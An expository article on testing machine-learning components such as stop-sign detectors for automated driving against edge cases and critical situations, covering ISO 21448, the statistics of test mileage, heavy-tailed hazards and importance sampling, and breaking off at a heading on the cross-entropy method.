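# Testing machine-learning components against critical situations and edge cases

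## What is tested, and what counts as a critical situation

Machine-learning components are trained models that do one job inside a larger machine, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image or marking out the track ahead of a train. Engineers test these components before the machine goes into use, but ordinary tests contain mostly common inputs. Testing against critical situations and edge cases is the part of safety engineering that covers rare inputs which a component may handle badly, and which can then lead to injury. Its methods come partly from the older study of software reliability and partly from safety standards for road vehicles. Most published examples involve automated driving or language models.

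### A component inside a system

A model that decides whether an image from a camera behind a car's windscreen shows a stop sign is, for example, a component. The system is the whole car, including its other sensors, its map, its path-planning software, its brakes and, in some cars, a driver ready to take over. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a handbook for suppliers of the European Space Agency, treats every component as a system in its own right once someone looks inside it. People who test a machine together therefore have to agree on what counts as the component and what counts as the system.

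To train a model to recognise stop signs, developers supply labelled images instead of writing down what a stop sign looks like. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training examples replace the written specification that a conventional part would have, and they always leave gaps because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Learning algorithms also tend to reach a low overall error rate by improving performance on common cases even when this worsens performance on rare ones.

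The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the designers built the system, such as kinds of road, weather and times of day. It may include snow, for example, without specifying whether snow falls on two days a year or a hundred. The operational distribution, which Strigini and Littlewood call the operational profile, adds how often each kind of input occurs in real use. The test distribution is how often each kind of input occurs in the tests, and it can differ greatly from the operational distribution.

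### The ordinary held-out test

Developers usually record and label many images and set some aside before training. After training, they run the model on this held-out set and compute one average score. For stop sign detection, a natural choice is the false negative rate, the share of real stop signs that the model misses.

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, explain that a model's test score carries over to the road only if the training images, the test images and the images the car will later record are all independent samples from the same distribution. The way images are recorded easily breaks this condition. Neighbouring frames of one drive are almost the same picture, so a model trained on one frame will score too well on the next. Developers who keep tuning a model against the same test set also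 inflate its score.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, examined a stop-sign recogniser. Their images came from a German benchmark with 43 classes of traffic sign, and the model missed 3.33% of the stop signs. The domain covered all weather conditions, but the test set did not include snow. When Sahu and Carlan added synthetic snow to the images, the miss rate rose to 32.6%. It is uncertain how far that figure applies to real snow. Willers and colleagues warn that a synthetic image can look realistic to a person and still differ from real images in its pixel values.

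Even with snow in the test set, a single average could have hidden the problem. Suppose that 1% of the test images showed snow, and that the miss rate was 32.6% on those images and 3.33% on the rest. The overall miss rate would be 0.99 × 3.33% + 0.01 × 32.6%, or about 3.6%. That is only 0.3 percentage points above the rate without snow, although the miss rate in snow is nearly ten times as high.

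### The same error with different consequences

An average also gives every miss the same weight. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car with an automatic emergency brake, travelling at 30 km/h. Common metrics count one miss whether the model overlooks a pedestrian 500 metres away, where the error will almost certainly not matter, or one directly in front of the car, where it may kill.

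The same is true of stop signs. If the model misses a sign where two farm tracks cross and nobody else is around, the car rolls through without harm. If a lorry is coming along the other track, the same error can end in a collision, even though the image of the sign is the same. The collision may still be avoided if the car stops because its map marks the junction, or if either driver brakes. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing driving automation, includes the reactions of drivers in other vehicles among the things that can avert harm.

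It also matters whether misses occur in a row. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame can bridge a single missed frame, as Willers and colleagues note, but a run of misses is far more serious. If the model missed 3.33% of frames independently of one another, the chance of ten misses in a row would be below one in a hundred trillion. But misses cluster, because snow that covers the sign in one frame also covers it in the next. Strigini and Littlewood face the same problem in control software, where successive sensor readings are strongly correlated, and they often treat a whole stretch of operation as one input. For the stop-sign model, one input would then be a whole approach to a junction rather than a single image.

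A critical situation is one in which poor performance by the component would cause the whole system to violate a safety goal. The junction is critical because of the lorry, whether or not the model recognises the sign.

An edge case is a rare or unexpected input that exposes a defect in the component. It need not look unusual to a person. The neural networks that Willers and colleagues discuss compute their outputs from pixel values and not from the meaning of a scene, so people can hardly tell in advance which scenes a network will get wrong. Anyone would expect difficulty with a sign half covered by snow, but the model might also fail on a clean sign in slightly odd light. An edge case on an empty road does no harm, while a busy junction in clear daylight is critical even if the model handles it every time. The accidents that ordinary tests fail to predict tend to come from edge cases in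 critical situations.

### Faults, failures and the division in ISO 21448

A fault is a defect or disturbance inside the system, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that may follow from it. A cracked lens, a corrupted number in the model's memory and a weakness in what the model has learned about snow are all faults. Each can lie dormant until an input triggers it. If the model then misses a sign, the model has failed, but the car has not yet failed. Strigini and Littlewood treat a component's failure as an error inside the larger system, which may or may not spread.

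Car makers handle faults in electronics and software under ISO 26262. But a camera model can endanger people even when every part works as its designers intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), often abbreviated to SOTIF, covers that case. It lists several causes of danger, including an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to varied sensor input, which it identifies as particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. ISO acknowledges that an insufficiency could also be considered a systematic fault, as it is under the broad sense of "fault".

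In the running example, the insufficiency is poor recognition of snowy signs, the triggering condition is snow on the sign, and the hazardous behaviour is driving past the sign. Harm also requires a scenario in which this behaviour can lead to it, which here is the junction with the lorry. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points to the standard's diagrams, in which a hazardous event arises from a hazard combined with such a scenario.

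ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether anyone knows of them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a clean sign in daylight | Area 4: an untried sign design that the model happens to recognise |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: a snowy sign, once a test has revealed the weakness | Area 3: a weakness that no one has yet come across |

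The two hazardous areas call for different evidence. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the standard as requiring developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and modify the function until that risk is acceptable. For unknown scenarios, developers must show by statistics-based testing that the remaining risk is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm would be. Fifty rare known scenarios could therefore carry less risk than one unknown scenario that occurs on every wet slip road.

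Scenarios can move from one area to another. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, any unknown hazardous scenario that developers discover during validation becomes a known one, which they can then try to make harmless. Nobody can count the unknown hazardous scenarios that remain in Area 3. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are.

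Willers and colleagues hold that targeted tests suit known or predictable cases, but they probably go too far in claiming that unpredictable problems come to light only by chance, in randomly collected field data. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews algorithms that search a simulator for failures nobody had specified beforehand, and it lists discovering new failure modes among the uses of such a search. However, a simulator contains only what its builders put into it, so the claim still holds for problems that depend on what they left out.

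### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks, and a little notation makes the difference exact. Let $x$ be everything that can vary in the car's surroundings during one approach to a junction, such as the snowfall or the speed of the lorry. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of that combination in real use, $f(x)$ the course of events that results, and $\psi$ the set of courses of events that satisfy a safety requirement, for instance that the car never enters an occupied junction. Falsification is the search for any failure at all:

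$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi.$$

The second task is to find the most likely failure, the failing $x$ with the largest $p(x)$. The third is to estimate the probability of failure,

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the requirement is broken and zero otherwise, and the average runs over combinations in their natural proportions.

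Falsification does not require knowledge of $p(x)$, because any failing combination counts, however unlikely. Finding one proves that a defect exists and gives engineers something to repair. But *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. A long list of failures may therefore contain many versions of the same one, and its length does not indicate $P_{\text{fail}}$, the figure that matters when deciding whether to approve the car.

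Strigini and Littlewood define the size of a software fault as the probability that it causes a failure on an input drawn at random from the operational distribution. They cite an analysis of field data by Adams (1984), in which about 30% of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could remove many faults of that size and hardly improve reliability. Whether the team can ignore them depends on how many copies of the software are running and how serious a failure would be. Five thousand years is about 44 million hours, which 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would accumulate in about 14 months.

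Readers can easily confuse the two tasks, as the stop-sign figures show. Sahu and Carlan regard a test set as good if it confronts the component with problematic inputs, and they expect the score to get worse. By that measure, the 32.6% result was a success at finding problems. It does not estimate how often the car would miss a stop sign over a year, since most days have no snow. For the same reason, Willers and colleagues caution against adding rare scenarios to the set used to estimate general performance. The opposite confusion is also possible. A long series of ordinary test drives without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit falls only in proportion to the distance driven. Such a series does not show where a remaining fault lies.

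### Three remedies

Fault injection tests whether a system survives a given fault. Engineers introduce the fault on purpose, for example by freezing the camera image or altering a stored number in the model, and observe whether the car still stops at the sign. ISO 21448 gives the injection of potential triggering conditions as an example of a verification measure, which extends the idea from defects inside the car to circumstances outside it. Past incidents are one source of both faults and triggering conditions. The results show whether the system copes with a fault when it occurs, but how often it occurs has to be determined from other evidence.

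Tail sampling is used to find rare failures and estimate how often they occur. Plain Monte Carlo draws junction approaches at their natural frequency and counts the failures, but almost every draw is uneventful. Tail sampling draws mainly from the rare and dangerous part of the operational distribution, with more snow and more crossing lorries than real roads have. Failures then appear sooner, but their raw count is far too high. Importance sampling corrects the count by weighting each result by its natural frequency relative to its frequency in the sampling scheme. The same runs can therefore be used both to find failures and to measure their probability, as long as the tester has a sound estimate of the operational distribution $p(x)$. If snowy junctions are twice as common as the tester assumed, their estimated contribution to the failure probability will be half the true value.

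Test-set analysis looks for conditions missing from the test set. The analyst lists the conditions in the operational design domain and checks which of them, alone or in combination, the test set contains. The share present is the test set's coverage. Sahu and Carlan identified snow this way, as a missing label. Willers and colleagues recommend checking frequencies too, because a single snowy image is enough for snow to count as covered. The model may handle the missing conditions correctly, so someone still has to run it on those inputs to find out whether it fails. Coverage is also measured only against the listed conditions, so if no one thought to list signs with stickers on them, the analyst can report full coverage of a test set that has none.

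## The statistics of why ordinary trials miss rare hazards

Suppose that a car mishandles one in every 10,000 approaches to a stop-sign junction, because that is how often snow on the sign coincides with a crossing lorry. Engineers test it on 1,000 approaches drawn at random from normal use. They will most probably see nothing wrong. Each approach has a 0.9999 chance of passing without a failure, so if the approaches are independent, all 1,000 pass with a probability of 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 90%. In general, a hazard that arises with probability $p$ in each trial stays hidden through $n$ independent trials with probability

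$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is small, and it depends only on $pn$, the expected number of failures. After 10,000 approaches the engineers should expect one failure, but they still have a 37% chance of seeing none. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) base a formal objection to test mileage on this fact. They prove that after $1/p$ trials, a car with accident rate $p$ always has a substantial chance of having the same record as a car that never crashes.

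### What a clean record supports

Engineers do not know $p$. They know that they ran $n$ trials without a failure, and they want the largest $p$ that is still compatible with that record. The usual convention is to reject any value of $p$ that would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3.00$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

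$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}.$$

It therefore takes 30,000 clean approaches to support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the car fails on fewer than one in 10,000. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance. It does not mean that the car is safe with 95% probability. To state a probability of that kind, an assessor needs to judge how likely the car is to be safe before the test begins.

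Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the bound to road deaths. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as one trial, the number of miles without a death needed to show that a self-driving car is no worse is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}.$$

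A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015, though its successor Waymo has since driven far more.

The required mileage depends heavily on the confidence level. The same formula gives 64 million miles at 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, and 422 million at 99%. The death rate itself has hardly changed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road-safety agency, puts it at 1.10 for 2025. The agency's figure for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, as Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, and at that rate the requirement would be about 294 million miles.

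Testing for more frequent events takes far less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million clean miles are needed for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Some developers count a still more frequent event, the disengagement, in which a human test driver takes over. But few disengagements do not imply few deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that accidents stay in proportion to near-accidents in difficult, rare cases. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, add that as a car improves, its test driver may come to trust it too much and fail to take over when necessary, so that disengagements would fall partly because supervision had got worse.

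### Why a 20% improvement takes five billion miles

A test that requires zero deaths can reject a car that is safer than human drivers. A car that is 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, would cause 2.4 deaths on average over 275 million miles. It would have only a 9% chance of causing none and passing the test. To recognise that such a car is safer, the assessor has to let deaths occur, count them and compare the rate with the human one.

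Counts of rare events scatter. If the expected count is $x$, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{x}$. Let $\lambda_0$ be the human death rate per mile and $\lambda_1$ the car's. For the difference to stand out at 95% confidence, the gap between the two expected counts must be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which Kalra and Paddock turn into a distance:

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2 \approx 4.97 \text{ billion miles}.$$

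Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer car about 43 on average. The standard deviation of the car's count is 6.6, so a gap of 11 deaths is just large enough to detect. But the car's actual count will be above its average about half the time, and the test will then fail to show the improvement. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the fleet of 100 cars. The formula for the required distance divides by the square of the gap in death rates, so small improvements are impractical to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

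These are minimum figures, because the calculation treats the human death rate as a known constant. Kalra and Paddock point out that one year's deaths only estimate the underlying rate, and that the rate changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the fall since then came from better vehicle design. Allowing for that uncertainty would increase the distance required.

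### Starting from evidence gathered before the road test

The RAND calculation leaves out anything engineers knew about the car before it went on the road. Zhao and colleagues think this discards useful evidence, so they use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor describes the unknown failure rate with a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with the test results. But when the data contain few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a whole distribution in detail.

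The method asks for much less. The assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the car already meets an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and a floor below which no car's failure rate could lie. Many priors fit those statements. A theorem then identifies the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim, and the assessor has to use that one. For a clean record, this worst case puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\epsilon$ and the remaining $1-\theta$ on a rate just above the bound $p$ that the assessor hopes to establish. If the car missed its goal, in other words, the method assumes that it missed in the way that is hardest to detect. The assessor reaches 95% confidence after

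$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

miles without a death.

In the main example of Zhao and colleagues, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, so $\epsilon = 1.09\times10^{-10}$, but the claim is only that the car is as safe as human drivers, so $p = 1.09\times10^{-8}$. The requirement drops from 275 million miles to 69 million with $\theta = 0.9$ and rises to 476 million with $\theta = 0.1$. The break-even point is near $\theta = 0.5$, where the formula gives 273 million. An assessor who starts at $\theta = 0.95$ needs no road miles, so the required mileage depends heavily on the prior.

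So the reduction in testing depends on being 90% sure, before any public road test, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, for example one that brings the car to a halt, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The record of similar systems and failure-free simulation could add to it. Such confidence is plausible for a subsystem that monitors the car's speed and distance to obstacles, but less so for one that relies on the same camera model that misses snowy signs, since the two would then fail together. However far the car drives, the assessor can never claim a rate lower than $\epsilon$, because the prior does not support a lower one.

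With $\theta = 0.9$ and everything else as before, a single death raises the theorem's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. The RAND approach with one death permitted would need about 435 million. The conservative method's requirement rises more because the worst-case prior shifts. After a death, the most pessimistic assumption is that a car meeting its goal would have had a rate at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at $10^{-15}$ per mile. A death would be almost impossible for such a car, so the one that occurred is strong evidence against the goal having been met. A higher floor would reduce this effect, but the assessor would have to justify it.

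A developer will probably redesign the car after a death, and Zhao and colleagues noted in 2019 that the redesign may make the old data obsolete.

### Heavy tails

So far $p$ has been a single number, but a car's failure rate is the sum of the rates of many separate hazards, and engineers repair the ones they find. How much those repairs lower the total depends on how it is divided among the hazards. Philip Koopman, who works on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) of a car that encounters one unsafe surprise every million miles. If the total comes from 100,000 kinds of surprise, each arising once in 100 billion miles, then a billion miles of testing reveals 1% of them. Repairing all of those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

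In a simplified example, car A has 1,000 hazards, each of which arises once in a million miles, and car B has 100,000, each of which arises once in 100 million miles. Both cars meet a hazard every 1,000 miles on average, so counting incidents could not tell them apart before any repairs. Engineers drive each car for a million miles and then repair every hazard they saw.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
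| Number of hazards | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Encounters expected in a million miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different hazards seen | 632 | 995 |
| Share of all hazards seen | 63% | 1% |
| Miles between encounters after the repairs | 2,718 | 1,010 |

The engineers make over 50% more repairs to Car B than to Car A but gain almost nothing from them. Many of the encounters in Car A are repeats, which means that the engineers are running out of new hazards to find, while nearly every encounter in Car B is new. The engineers would have to drive 100 million miles to see 63% of Car B's hazards.

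If hazard $i$ arises at rate $\lambda_i$ per mile, the rate left after $n$ miles and perfect repairs is, on average,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i n}.$$

Hazards much more common than $1/n$ add almost nothing to the sum, while those much rarer than $1/n$ count almost in full. The sum is also the rate at which new hazards appear at mile $n$. This supports the suggestion in Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) to track how often testers meet new surprises. But the $3/n$ bound applies to surprises too, so a million miles without a new one shows only that they arise less than about three times per million miles. Not every surprise is fatal, but this limit is still hundreds of times the rate at which human drivers cause deaths. Koopman takes such a stretch to mean that finding more edge cases has become too expensive and that the developer now needs another way to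 assure safety.

How closely real roads resemble Car B's case is an empirical question. In 2018 Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the slide, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) is firmer, and treats the industry's reliance on remote human assistants as an admission that there are too many edge cases to catch. That reliance is consistent with a heavy tail, but also with a shorter tail that the industry has not yet finished working through.

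The table assumes that each repair removes exactly one hazard, but a repair may remove many or none. Suppose Car B's hazards fall into 1,000 families of 100, and retraining the model on one member fixes the whole family, as training on snowy signs might also help with muddy ones. Each family then arises once in a million miles, and Car B behaves just like Car A. Koopman accepts that generalising from observed cases to classes of unusual situation will help. However, the 2026 article warns that retraining does not always fix even the fault it targets, possibly because developers now train one large model to do the whole driving task. Published mileage alone does not show which effect is stronger.

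### Scores that give every case the same weight

A rare hazard can also appear in a test without changing the result, because an average score counts every miss equally, as Willers and colleagues objected. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) make the same objection in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* and add that such scores ignore each example's context, such as whether a picture of a stop sign also contains pedestrians or cyclists.

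In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 stop-sign images, 100 also show a pedestrian stepping into the road. Detector X misses the sign in 100 images of empty roads, while Detector Y misses it in all 100 images with a pedestrian, so both score 99%. Correcting ten of Detector Y's errors would raise its score to 99.1% and rank it above Detector X, although it would still miss the sign in 90% of the images where a miss matters most.

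In the previous section's notation, an error rate averages the errors over $p(x)$, while the expected harm averages the errors multiplied by their severity. The two measures rank models the same way only when severity is unrelated to where the errors fall, which there is little reason to expect. Darkness, for example, makes pedestrians harder for both the camera and other drivers to see.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues also direct this criticism at much of the work on robustness, which tests models on data from changed conditions. Such work replaces one reference distribution with another and still reports how likely an error is. The researchers recommend that developers write test cases for particular corner cases, as software engineers do, and assign a severity to each failure. Their paper contains no experiment, so it does not show how often the average misleads. Developers who follow the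 recommendation still need to estimate error rates. If a detector makes no mistakes on the 100 images with pedestrians, the bound of $3/n$ means it could still miss up to 3% of the signs in such images. The 9,900 other images do not tighten that bound unless the developer can argue that success on them carries over to images with pedestrians.

### Easy miles

The same reasoning applies to the miles driven in a road test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a developer can collect "low value" miles on empty roads, where no other road user challenges the car's decisions. Koopman makes the point with a simulated car that circles the same block a billion times in the same weather, whose excellent record would prove very little.

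Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but only 1% of them in bad weather, while customers will do 20% of their driving in bad weather. The clean record in bad weather covers 2.75 million miles, which supports an upper bound of about 109 deaths per 100 million such miles. Weighted by the customers' 20%, bad weather alone could contribute up to 22 deaths per 100 million miles of ordinary use. That is 20 times the human rate, even though the bound from all 275 million miles seemed to match it. The factor of 20 is the ratio of the two shares, and it becomes infinite for a condition that the tests leave out altogether. Testers can bring the ratio below 1 by driving a larger share of their miles in bad weather than customers will, which is the idea behind tail sampling.

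Low-risk miles also distort comparisons with human drivers. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that companies have an incentive to compare their own driving in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. The national rate of 1.09 covers motorcycles, drunk drivers and icy roads. A robotaxi service that runs at low speed in a sunny city should easily achieve a lower rate, but that would be weak evidence that it is safer than a sober person driving the same streets.

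### Software updates

Test mileage is evidence about the version of the software that drove it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strictest view, that changing one line of the planning software resets the count of miles to zero, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. They estimate that it would take 30 billion miles to show that a car meets their target of being a thousand times safer than a human driver, so starting again is not feasible. Koopman (2025) lists software updates, possibly weekly, among the threats to any such calculation. Repairs are updates too, so a team that fixes a hazard it found in testing weakens the evidence from that testing.

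Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old version's evidence can count towards the new one. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, with the same 90% prior as before. If the assessor is certain the new version is no worse, all of that evidence carries over and no further driving is necessary. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. Old evidence therefore keeps most of its value only when there are very strong grounds for thinking the update did no harm. Such grounds are hard to establish for a retrained neural network, because its behaviour can change on inputs unrelated to the repair.

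Perception components are somewhat easier to test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues exempt sensing from their strict rule because engineers can run a new model on stored recordings. A recorded image of a stop sign stays the same whichever model processes it, whereas other drivers respond to how the car drives. But repeatedly tuning a model against the same recordings inflates its score, as with any held-out set.

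### Where independence and a stable environment matter

The formula $(1-p)^n$ requires that every trial has the same failure probability and that the trials are independent. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, give reasons to doubt that a fleet of cars meets these conditions. All the cars run the same software with the same defects, and unusual events such as a blizzard, a clock change or pedestrians in Halloween costumes affect many of them at once.

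Suppose a car has the same average death rate as human drivers, but all its failures happen on one date each year. A fleet of 100 such cars that drives 275 million miles over 12.5 years will meet that date about a dozen times, and its chance of a clean record is roughly the 5% that the formula predicts. A fleet of about 4,600 cars could cover the same distance in 100 consecutive days, but it would drive in only part of the year and miss the date 73% of the time. When failures cluster in this way, a clean record is more likely than the formula predicts, so the bound of $3/n$ is too optimistic.

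Kalra and Paddock used the RAND figures to argue that developers cannot prove a low death rate by test driving before release. That argument still holds if failures cluster, conditions change with the seasons or the software is updated often, because all three tend to increase the necessary distance. The figures are much weaker evidence that a developer has met the standard after driving 275 million miles, because that claim requires miles to be independent and the failure rate to be constant. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 69 million miles depends on the same assumptions. They acknowledge that these may not hold but defend them as a first approximation, arguing that a fixed safety subsystem could keep the car's overall failure rate steady while the learned parts change.

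The heavy-tail argument depends less on these assumptions. Average rates add up whether or not the hazards are independent, so Cars A and B would still start out equal. The shares of 63% and 1% do assume independent encounters. Clustering would lower both, because the same hazards would recur together while others did not appear. Changing roads would add to the problem, because new kinds of vehicle or road sign would create hazards while engineers were still working through the existing ones. The criticism of average scores needs neither assumption, since it concerns what a score adds up and would hold even if the test set matched the road perfectly.

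## The mathematics of sampling from the tail

A clean record of $n$ trials limits a failure probability to about $3/n$. To estimate the probability itself, engineers need failures to count. Let $F$ be the set of situations in which the car breaks its safety requirement. The failure probability is then the average of the indicator $\mathbf{1}_F(x)$ over the operational distribution $p(x)$:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_p[\mathbf{1}_F(x)] = \int \mathbf{1}_F(x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

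After $N$ runs of plain Monte Carlo, the share that failed has a standard error, relative to $P_{\text{fail}}$, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P_{\text{fail}}}{N P_{\text{fail}}}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N P_{\text{fail}}}}.$$

A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. The expected number of failures is $N P_{\text{fail}}$, so this takes about $100/P_{\text{fail}}$ runs. For the car that mishandles one junction approach in 10,000, that is a million simulated approaches, compared with the 30,000 failure-free approaches needed for the upper limit. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), which deals with accidents caused by perception errors, gives ten billion as the number of simulations needed for a 1% error when the event has a probability of one in a million.

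### Weighting the draws

Let $q(x)$ be the proposal distribution, the one from which importance sampling draws. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the integral unchanged:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int \mathbf{1}_F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_q[\mathbf{1}_F(x)\,w(x)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The tester therefore draws $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from $q$ and computes

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_F(x_i)\,w(x_i).$$

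The estimate is unbiased because each term in the sum has the expected value $P_{\text{fail}}$, by the line above, and so does their average. The proof requires $q(x)$ to be positive wherever a failure can occur. If $q(x)$ is zero over part of $F$, the estimate is too low on average. Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026) point out in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* that drawing more samples does not remove this bias.

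An unbiased estimate can still scatter widely. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\int_F \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx - P_{\text{fail}}^2\right),$$

which is large when the proposal rarely produces failures that are common in real use. The best proposal is the failure distribution itself, $q^*(x) = \mathbf{1}_F(x)\,p(x)/P_{\text{fail}}$, in which only failures appear and in their natural proportions. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, give the short proof: every draw from $q^*$ fails and has the weight $p/q^* = P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single draw gives the exact answer. But nobody can sample from $q^*$ directly without knowing which situations fail, and computing the weights would require $P_{\text{fail}}$, the unknown. Practical methods look for a usable distribution close to it.

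### A car that fails in glare

Let $x$ be the brightness of the scene at a junction, scaled to have a standard normal distribution, and suppose the car fails whenever glare pushes $x$ above 4. Then $P_{\text{fail}} \approx 0.0000317$, so plain Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%.

Now take the same bell curve centred on 4 as the proposal. Dividing one density by the other gives the weight $w(x) = e^{8-4x}$. Half of the draws are failures, with weights that fall from 0.00034 at $x=4$ to 0.000006 at $x=5$. The integral in the variance formula works out as

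$$\int_4^\infty \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx = e^{16}\,\Pr(X>8) \approx 5.53\times10^{-9} \approx 5.51\,P_{\text{fail}}^2,$$

where $X$ is a standard normal variable. The relative variance of one draw is therefore 4.51, and a 10% error takes $4.51/0.1^2$, or about 450 draws. That is one seven-thousandth of the plain Monte Carlo requirement.

### The missed region

Suppose the car also fails in darkness, when $x$ is below −4. The true failure probability doubles to 0.0000633. The proposal is still centred on 4, and −4 is eight standard deviations away, so a draw lands in the dark region with probability about $6\times10^{-16}$. In practice, all 450 draws miss it. The estimate is near 0.0000317 with a standard error of 10%, and the true value is ten standard errors higher.

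The estimator is still unbiased. A draw at −4 would have a weight of $e^{24}$, about 26 billion, and such draws would bring the average up to the right value over an enormous number of repetitions. By the variance formula, reducing the true error to 10% would take about $10^{17}$ draws, compared with 1.6 million for plain Monte Carlo.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result, in which the true relative error grows exponentially as the regions move outwards while the error measured from the sample still looks acceptable. They also saw the effect in a test problem with two inputs and two failure regions. A proposal with a single peak found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, even though the measured relative error was mostly below 5%.

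Once the tester knows about the dark region, centring half of the draws on 4 and half on −4 brings the number needed back to about 450. Arief and colleagues prove that such a mixture is efficient if it has a component at the most likely failure in every region, but someone has to find all the regions first. That search can take too much computation when there are many inputs. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that finding every region may be unnecessary. For instance, if the car's failures in the dark occurred only below −6, missing them would lower the estimate by just 0.003%. However, the tester needs a reason to believe that an undiscovered region is that improbable.

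### The cross-entropy method

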